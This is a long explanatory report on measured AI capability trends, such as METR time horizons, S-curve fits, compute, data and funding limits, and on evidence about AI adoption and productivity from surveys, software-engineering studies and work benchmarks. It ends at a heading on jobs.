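In May 2026, METR added the most recent model in this series, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned the same day that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To find the point at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it can do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the length of the rest. When a model solves some of the hardest tasks in the set, the results still show that it is better than its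 predecessors, but not by how much. That is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours.

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated both after allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

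Doubling the horizon may also be easier at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and OpenAI's o1 at the end of 2024, so part of the apparent acceleration since 2023 may come from how difficulty varies with task length. Since then, the horizon has risen from one hour to 12, entirely within the harder range.

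METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

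### An S-curve through the same data

Exponential growth has to end at some point. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that it might already be ending. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, up to one that OpenAI released in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off in the shape of an S:

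h = C / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

C is the ceiling, k sets the speed of growth, and t₀ is the inflection point, the date after which growth starts to slow. Their best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. They presented this curve as a plausible alternative to METR's exponential trend, but said continued exponential growth was also plausible.

The date is enough to estimate the ceiling. At the inflection t equals t₀, so the exponential term is 1 and h is C/2, half the ceiling. On METR's older set of tasks, which Ge and colleagues used, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes in July. The curve must have been at about 100 minutes at the inflection in early June, so its ceiling is about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

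Later models passed that level quickly. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the older tasks, though the interval included 200. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, more than three times the 200-minute ceiling. The comparison is slightly unfair, because METR's new tasks raised the estimates for o3 and GPT-5 by 29 and 55 percent. Raising the ceiling by the same percentages gives 4 to 5 hours, which is around the bottom of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 but far below its central estimate.

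The 2026 measurements are a weaker test of Ge and colleagues' second model, which treats a system's ability as the product of two S-curves. One curve is for the basic language model, and the other is for reasoning, the training that teaches a model to work through a problem before answering. The first curve reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was due to reach its own in June 2026. The model predicted almost the same horizons as METR's exponential until about July 2026, then a plateau unless developers made another breakthrough as large as reasoning. The continued growth in METR's November update is evidence against this model, but a few months of data are not enough to be conclusive.

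### Why early data cannot show where growth will end

The first part of an S-curve looks like an exponential. If a logistic curve and an exponential start out identically, the formula above implies that the logistic is below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. When the horizon is at 10 percent of its ceiling, for example, the gap is 10 percent. Nobody could see a gap that small in METR's data, where the top of a recent interval is more than five times the central estimate.

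If the ceiling were 120 hours, for example, a model with a 12-hour horizon would be only 10 percent below the exponential trend. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon would take about another year to reach half the ceiling, where growth starts to slow. Fitting a curve to the early part alone can't reliably locate the ceiling because, as METR points out, small changes in the data can move the estimate enormously. The failure of one S-curve therefore refutes a ceiling of 3 or 4 hours but is very weak evidence against a ceiling of several weeks.

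The same arithmetic also counts against a plateau near the present level. If the best models were close to the top of a smooth S-curve, growth would have slowed visibly by now. An S-curve that still looks exponential has probably not reached half its ceiling, so the horizon on such a curve would at least double before levelling off. Progress would stop near the present level only if it stopped suddenly, for example because developers ran out of money or chips.

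*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nobody has a scale on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the measure. For the same models, a graph of horizons in hours can curve upwards while a graph of the logarithm of those horizons is a straight line, and a percentage score on a test has to flatten as it approaches 100. It is safer to ask what AI can do this year that it could not do last year, and how many tasks remain.

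### Mathematics and cost

That list has shortened fastest in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post by djbinder (2026), ranks open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four. Counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs, made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300, a slightly smaller share than among human results over the past decade. The number resolved each year will eventually fall even if AI keeps improving, because the supply of famous problems is limited.

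FrontierMath, a set of math problems that take experts hours or days, has followed a similar course. The best models solved about 10 percent of the problems at the start of 2025 and 25 percent by that October (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, 2025). By September 2026 the best score was 94 percent (Benjamin Todd, *AI wasn't overhyped*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues add that the gains in 2025 came largely without bigger training runs, which suggests that developers still had better techniques to find.

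AI is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering a PhD-level science test with 75 percent accuracy cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. That 750-fold fall was much faster than the average, so it should not be expected for every task. Falling costs let a firm use last year's best model on work where it was too expensive before, though they do not make the best model any better.

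Mathematics, however, is unusually well suited to current training methods because a computer can check a proof. The mathematical results are therefore strong evidence against a general halt in AI progress in 2026, but weaker evidence that AI will get better at deciding which shop to open or whom to hire.

### Facts, judgement and robots

Some weaknesses have lasted through all this progress, including guessing. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses on factual questions it cannot answer correctly. In November 2026 the rate was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 11 and 4 percent for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. Such large differences between leading models suggest that guessing depends on how developers train a model and is not a fixed limit of the technology.

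Models' poor judgement about research looks harder to fix. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. With only 92 pairs, chance could move a model's score by about 10 points, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near 50 percent and one scored below it. Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of judgement, but if models' judgement were improving as fast as their mathematics, the newer models should have shown some gain.

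METR's November update supports the same conclusion. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor, whose case for slow diffusion depends partly on this distinction, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

Progress is also slower where AI has to act in the physical world. In a 2025 study of several fields, METR found that horizons on software and reasoning tasks were doubling every few months. Tesla's self-driving software took about 20 months to double the time it could drive before a person had to take over. Developers trained language models on text people had already written, but there is no comparable store of recorded movements for robots, and a robot that learns by trial and error can break things. The gap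 matters because substantial automation would be hard to reach by automating desk work alone.

### Research inside the AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish how well AI does their own research, which is messier than a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company's agents completed 23 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October they completed 46 percent. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

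In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind to argue that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do. Naam calculates that in real work, AI succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations of METR's trend give 80 percent horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that between June and October, OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly than forecast.

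OpenAI's figures for March and October help explain why people looking at the same company can disagree about how fast AI is improving. If the typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula can turn each pair of success rates into a rough curve.

| OpenAI research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
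| 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80 percent horizon hardly changed. Fitting a curve through two points is crude, and the 80 percent figures extend it well beyond the data. But one would expect this pattern if agents were learning to do long tasks while still failing at many short ones for reasons unrelated to length, such as an ambiguous request. The 80 percent horizon matters more to an employer who wants to stop checking AI's work.

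There is also evidence that progress has sped up. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that by October the company was improving its AI on easily measured tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, and ruled out extra computing power as the cause. However, Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.

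Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material could have helped competitors. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

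A public experiment gave less impressive results. METR asked six models to shorten the training time of a small language model, a problem on which volunteers had already made 82 improvements. People spend roughly $2,500 for each further 1 percent reduction. With up to $10,000 a run, GPT-5.5 achieved about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, while two older models made no real progress, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Models still went from no real progress to these small gains in about a year, and the newest ones tested were a generation behind those of late 2026.

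### Computing power and better methods

All these trends depend on inputs that have grown very fast. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the largest models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Its report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) concluded that by 2030 developers could probably train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, which is roughly where fourfold annual growth would lead. Electricity would limit training at about that scale, and chips at about 50,000 times GPT-4. If developers solved only the electricity problem, fourfold annual growth could continue for about 14 more months before chips limited it.

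Developers also learn to do more with the same computers. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months has the same effect as multiplying computing power by 2.8 each year. If the supply of computers stopped growing but methods kept improving at that rate, AI would still advance at a bit under half its former pace.

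It is doubtful whether methods would keep improving at that rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce past gains with small models and could account for only a small part of them. Most of the rest came from methods whose benefits appear only at large scale, mainly the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers also need computers to test new ideas, so slower growth in computing power would slow the search for better methods.

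AI progress may already be losing a temporary boost from the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, or training by practice and reward. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of the cost of training, so developers could expand it much faster than their total budget. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning took a large share of computing power, because it could then grow only as fast as the total. METR's measurements up to May showed no such slowdown.

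### Electricity, chips and data

A shortage of electricity is more likely to delay larger AI models than to end progress. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and projected that their consumption would roughly double by 2030, to a little under 3 percent. The difficulty is getting enough power to one place quickly, rather than finding enough worldwide. Epoch AI's 2024 report projected that the largest single sites would reach 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and a large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. A developer that cannot get a big enough grid connection can spread a training run over several sites or build its own gas-fired power station, but both take time and money.

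Chips are harder to replace. A few companies make the most advanced ones, and the same report identified the main bottlenecks as packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and production of the fast memory itself. New factories take years to build. Rents for old Nvidia chips rose in 2026, which suggests that demand already exceeded supply. A war or blockade around Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could halt growth in computing power far more abruptly than these shortages, and is one of the few events that could stop AI close to its present level.

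Text is the input that could run out first. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text (a token is a word or part of a word) and that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. That period has begun without an obvious slowdown in AI progress. One reason is that a model can generate its own practice material when a computer can check the answers. For example, it can attempt a million programming problems and learn from the solutions that work.

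This helps much less with work that needs judgement, because a computer cannot mark it. If data runs short, AI could therefore handle ever longer tasks in software and mathematics but make little progress in management or research taste. The 2026 test results already look somewhat like this.

### Money

Finance could limit AI before electricity or chips do. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. By Wiblin's estimate, the whole industry is spending about $600 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2026. If that sum also grew 2.4-fold a year, it would reach $8.3 trillion in 2029, or about 7 percent of world output. Developers could keep training costs growing for a while by giving training a larger share of their computers, but that would leave fewer to serve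 paying customers. Growth in spending will almost certainly have to slow before 2030 unless AI has begun to raise output on a large scale by then.

Investors became more nervous in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent in a day and ended about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Shares fell again on 4 December.

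Lower share prices make it more expensive for a company to raise money by selling shares, and they can make lenders more cautious. The effect so far seems limited, and investors have remained willing to buy AI shares. Two weeks after the November fall, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. Its shares dropped below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45 percent above it, Fortune reported. The largest technology companies can also pay for much of their building from the profits of their other businesses, so a lasting fall would first hurt developers without such profits.

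*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in computing power would affect AI time horizons. Time horizons and computing power have both grown at steady rates since 2019. In the paper's model, better methods also depend on computing power, so the growth rate of horizons is proportional to that of computing power. If computing power doubled every year instead of quadrupling, its growth rate on a logarithmic scale would halve, and the horizon would take 262 days to double instead of 131. The horizon would then take 33 months instead of 16 to grow from 12 hours to a working month, about 167 hours.

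The delay gets much longer if growth keeps slowing. Using OpenAI's projections of its computing power, Whitfill and colleagues found that AI would reach an 80 percent horizon of one month seven years later than the simple trend suggests. If computing power stopped growing, the horizon in their model would stop growing too. They assume that better methods need ever more computing power, so this conclusion would be too pessimistic if AI systems became good enough at research to find better methods with the computers they already had.

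## How far AI has spread and what it has done to productivity

About a fifth of American firms use AI. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they have used it in any business function in the previous two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent were using it from December 2025 to early May 2026, and 20 to 23 percent expected to be using it six months later. TechInformed cites a US Bureau of Economic Analysis figure of just over 21 percent for the second quarter of 2026.

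Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. In the third quarter of 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by 25 percent within six months, but it grew by only 14 percent. At the end of 2025 a little over 20 percent of firms expected to be using AI by the middle of 2026, which was almost exactly right. Their latest expectations imply steady growth of a few percentage points a year or somewhat more.

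AI use is highest in large firms and office work. Your AI Reference's *Census data shows AI adoption gap between large and small U.S. firms* (2026) reports that 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with less than 20 percent of those with four or fewer. The rate was 39.7 percent in the information sector, which includes software and media, and 33.9 percent in finance and insurance. Rates were far lower in agriculture, transport and construction, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

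### Why surveys disagree

Other surveys give figures from 6 to 41 percent for roughly the same period, and most of them can be right at once.

| What the survey measures | Share | When |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | about 9% | mid-2025 |
| Firms using AI in any business function | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| The same firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
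| Workers using generative AI for work | 41% | November 2025 |
| Working hours in which people use AI | just under 6% | late 2025 |

A change in the survey question explains the gap between the top two rows. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services"; it then broadened the question to cover any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used ChatGPT to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no to the old question but had to answer yes to the new one. Joining the two series would therefore show adoption nearly doubling in a few months, mostly because of the new wording. Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that adoption also grew under the old wording, by 68 percent in the year to September 2025.

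Weighting firms by employment matters almost as much. Suppose a town has nine shops with two employees each and one factory with 82. If only the factory uses AI, 10 percent of the town's firms use it, but 82 percent of its workers are at a firm that does. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weighting by employment raises the national figure from 18 to 32 percent. The weighted figure better indicates how much of the economy AI could affect, because a firm's influence on output depends on its size.

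Workers report more AI use than their employers do. If 41 percent of workers use generative AI for work but only 32 percent are at firms that report using any AI, then at least 9 percent of workers seem to use it at firms that say they don't. The exact figure is uncertain because the two surveys have different samples. An employee can use a chatbot without telling anyone, so the manager who fills in the government's survey may not know.

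### How much people use it

Most surveys count a worker who asks a chatbot one question a week as a user, so the share of working hours spent using AI is more informative. *AI ökar tempot*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, describes an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco which found that people use AI in just under 6 percent of working hours. With 41 percent of workers using AI, that works out to about 14 percent of the average user's working time, or a little under six hours in a 40-hour week.

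If AI makes those hours a quarter more productive, labour productivity is about 1.5 percent higher than it would be without AI. In the analysis, AI has so far added an estimated 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth. Both figures are based on assumptions about how much time AI saves, not on measured output. They do show that AI could be very useful to its users and still be hard to detect in national statistics.

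Economists at the Federal Reserve surveyed managers across many industries and concluded that AI adoption was widespread but shallow, as the Czech financial site Patria.cz reports in *Umělá inteligence jde zatím jen po povrchu*. Managers reported productivity gains of more than 2 percent in finance and highly skilled services, and smaller gains elsewhere. Firms that had not invested in AI blamed outdated technology, a lack of trained staff, worries about data and doubts about what AI can do, and a better model would remove only the last of these obstacles.

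The same survey found that AI depends less on equipment than earlier technologies did. Equipment accounted for only about 15 percent of the gains that firms attributed to AI, according to Patria.cz's *AI má jiný investiční cyklus, než předchozí technologie*, because ordinary firms rent AI by subscription. Subscriptions make AI easy to adopt but also easy to cancel, so a firm that subscribes has committed itself to much less than a factory owner who had bought electric motors.

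### What revenue can and cannot show

Sales are harder to exaggerate than survey answers. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for combined revenue of more than $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. Carollo and colleagues note that the companies that make AI models already produce a noticeable fraction of the American software industry's output. Customers who keep paying presumably think AI is worth at least its price.

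Yet $200 billion is only about 0.4 percent of what employers pay workers worldwide. That figure can understate how much work AI does, because AI is often far cheaper than the labour it replaces, and it leaves out free use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it. This value equals around half a percent of American GDP but is mostly not counted in it.

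Revenue can also grow much faster than useful output. At a software company described below, spending on Anthropic's coding tool rose twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while the number of code changes each developer submitted rose about 1.7-fold. The tool may still be good value, since $856 is about 8 percent of the monthly pay of an engineer who earns $125,000 a year. But an investor who used the tool's sales to estimate the company's extra output would have overestimated it by a factor of more than ten.

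### From lines of code to finished software

Software is the best place to follow AI's effects from a task to a finished product, because programmers leave a record of each step. They write lines of code and save them in small batches called commits. They then submit a set of changes, called a pull request, for colleagues to review. Once enough changes are ready, they publish a release that people can install.

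Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, before that tool was in wide use. They also ran the same comparison on non-AI tools to check that their results did not merely reflect bursts of enthusiasm. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

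| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Part of the gap arose because commits overstated the gain in useful work, since AI tends to write long programs and a program twice as long is not twice as useful. The rest arose at stages that still needed people, such as reviewing changes or deciding that a product was ready.

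Demirer and colleagues estimate a very low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. If the two matter equally and the human effort stays fixed, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only about 26 percent. A company could do better by moving programmers from writing code to reviewing it, which is one reason to expect the losses to shrink as firms reorganise.

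Another loss comes after release. The number of new applications grew quickly from the middle of 2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and more slowly in Google's Play Store. But total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, and a larger share of the applications had almost no users. These may be poor products, or customers may need time to discover them. The data are not enough to tell which.

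The study covers public code, so it misses software that companies write for themselves. A hospital's new scheduling program would never appear in an app store, even if it saved a lot of time. App-store downloads are therefore a weak measure of what AI has done for businesses, but Demirer and colleagues' figure for releases is still good evidence that extra code does not lead to an equal amount of extra software.

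### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double, within twelve months, the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for AI tools and didn't limit their use, so the paper treats the company's results as closer to the best case than to the average.

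It reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. But other things also changed, including the pressure to submit more. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then adjusted for the change among developers whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. If a developer who adopted AI went from 20 to 28 pull requests while the others went from 20 to 22, they would attribute a rise of about 27 percent to AI, not 40.

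On this basis, AI had raised output 1.46-fold by April 2026. Developers gained about 12 percent when they first adopted AI, and most of the remaining gain came as they used it more. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Two stricter methods compare each developer only with those who had not yet started using AI. They give average gains of roughly 14 and 18 percent, and neither result clearly rules out chance. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with experience.

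The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, although the easiest way to game the public target would have been to submit more, smaller ones. Developers also completed more new features and more bug fixes. They worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how much the extra code was worth to customers.

Most of the strain fell on the people who checked the work. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. AI took on more of the reviewing, and the share of pull requests it reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

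Quality did not visibly decline. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to submit a bug fix after an AI-written change. This is some evidence against the view that the need for checking will keep AI's gains small, since this company reduced human checking without an obvious drop in quality. However, the reversal rate reflects only mistakes that someone notices quickly, and a security hole or a confusing design can stay in a program for years.

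The gain also depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44 percent in projects started since 2022. The estimated gain in older projects was 12 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. Most large companies, banks and government agencies depend on old software, so the average firm would probably gain less than this one.

### METR's trials

Experiments can avoid the problem that keen programmers adopt AI first. In early 2025, METR let experienced open-source developers choose tasks from their own projects, then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers had thought AI was making them faster.

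That result, which sceptics often cite, no longer describes current tools. In August 2025, METR began a new trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates a time saving of 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from a 38 percent saving to a 9 percent slowdown for the returning developers and from a 15 percent saving to a 9 percent slowdown for the new ones.

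METR does not trust these numbers, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks where AI helps most, so METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have driven more people away.

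People's own estimates are much higher. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers. The median respondent said AI had tripled the speed of their work. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The difference makes sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use it to build an attractive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may not improve the research.

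Even the lower answers may be inflated. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

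### Tests on paid work

Two tests compare AI with professionals on paid work beyond programming. One of them, OpenAI's GDPval, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering. Experienced professionals compare AI's work with a human expert's without being told which is which. In the first results, they rated GPT-5's work as good or better 40.6 percent of the time, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that a version of GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9 percent by December 2025.

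More recent models are mainly compared with each other. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder at 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. As with chess ratings, a ten-point lead means winning about 51 percent of direct comparisons, so the three are practically level. The ratings do not measure how often any of them would beat a professional.

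The Remote Labor Index is a harder test, made up of 240 projects that freelancers had completed on the website Upwork, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, met this standard on 15.8 percent of projects. When the test came out less than a year earlier, the best score was 2.5 percent. Developers have released stronger models since July, so the rate is probably higher now.

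GPT-5.2 did far worse on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval, scoring at most 2.5 percent. Much of the difference comes from the kind of work each test involves. GDPval tasks mainly require documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and they include the necessary background. A freelance project in the Remote Labor Index might require a video, a working 3D model and a set of matching pictures. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 46 percent of early failures involved poor quality and 36 percent involved missing or unfinished parts. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom that did not match its crude 3D model.

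Some of the recent improvement came from spending more. The testers allowed $30 per project at first and $150 for Fable 5, and they added an AI critic that sends poor work back for another attempt. If every attempt used the full $150, each project that a client would accept would cost about $950, compared with the freelancers' average of $633. Few attempts reach the limit, so the true cost is lower, but a client would also have to review five failures for every success. Falling AI prices will reduce the cost of the attempts more than the work of reviewing them.

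Longer freelance projects were no harder for AI than short ones, which conflicts with the assumption behind METR's time horizons that difficulty rises with length. AI can finish in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours, yet it struggles to transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. A 12-hour horizon in software is therefore a poor guide to which freelance jobs AI can do.

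Even a perfect score on either test would not mean that AI could automate a profession. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that requires talking to the client, though finding out what the client wants is often the hard part of a real job.

### Building data centres and using them

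American productivity has improved since the 2010s, but AI does not seem to be the main reason. EIG's *Understanding AI and productivity* dates the improvement from the middle of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and puts growth since then at about 2.2 percent a year. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November 2026, Carollo and colleagues also conclude that the recent pickup is mostly due to causes that predate generative AI. They find that AI has had small effects on productivity and small, mixed effects on employment. They finished most of their analysis in June, so the paper cannot establish the effects of models released since then.

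The latest figures do not show an acceleration either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. Axios reported that GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the same quarter, which means it grew about 1.1 percent in those three months. The government had raised its first estimate of GDP growth partly because of business investment connected with AI.

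Investment of this kind raises GDP before anyone gains from using AI, but only by the part spent domestically. If a data centre costs $100 million and $60 million of that goes on imported chips, it adds $40 million to American GDP, because statisticians subtract imports. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* quotes the Harvard economist Jason Furman's estimate that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, but the calculation does not subtract imported equipment. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) subtracts imports and finds that AI-related spending still contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, though imports cancelled much of the gain in some quarters.

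To measure productivity gains from using AI, economists compare industries. Soto and colleagues group them by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in more exposed industries, such as information, finance and professional services, than in less exposed ones, such as construction and hospitality, but this was also true before generative AI, and the gap has not clearly widened. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but that this explains little of the national improvement, most of which came from a small group of industries. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) also links AI to higher productivity, though the results are less robust in an alternative version of the model.

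Mint also reports that research from the San Francisco Fed found underlying productivity gains close to zero after excluding the effect of investment. This seems to contradict the same bank's estimate that AI has contributed 0.25 to 0.5 points. Both can be true if AI helped while something else held productivity back, but it is safer to conclude that nobody can yet measure an effect this small.

The statistics may also miss some gains. Suppose an accountant uses AI to prepare tax returns in half the time and halves her fees. If statisticians measure her output by her income and miss the price cut, she will seem to have produced half as much. Firms also spend working hours learning to use AI and redesigning jobs. The statistics count those hours as input but don't count the resulting knowledge as output. Both problems are real, but they also arose with earlier technologies, and we can't tell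 from them how large the missing gains are.

### Jobs, pay and young workers

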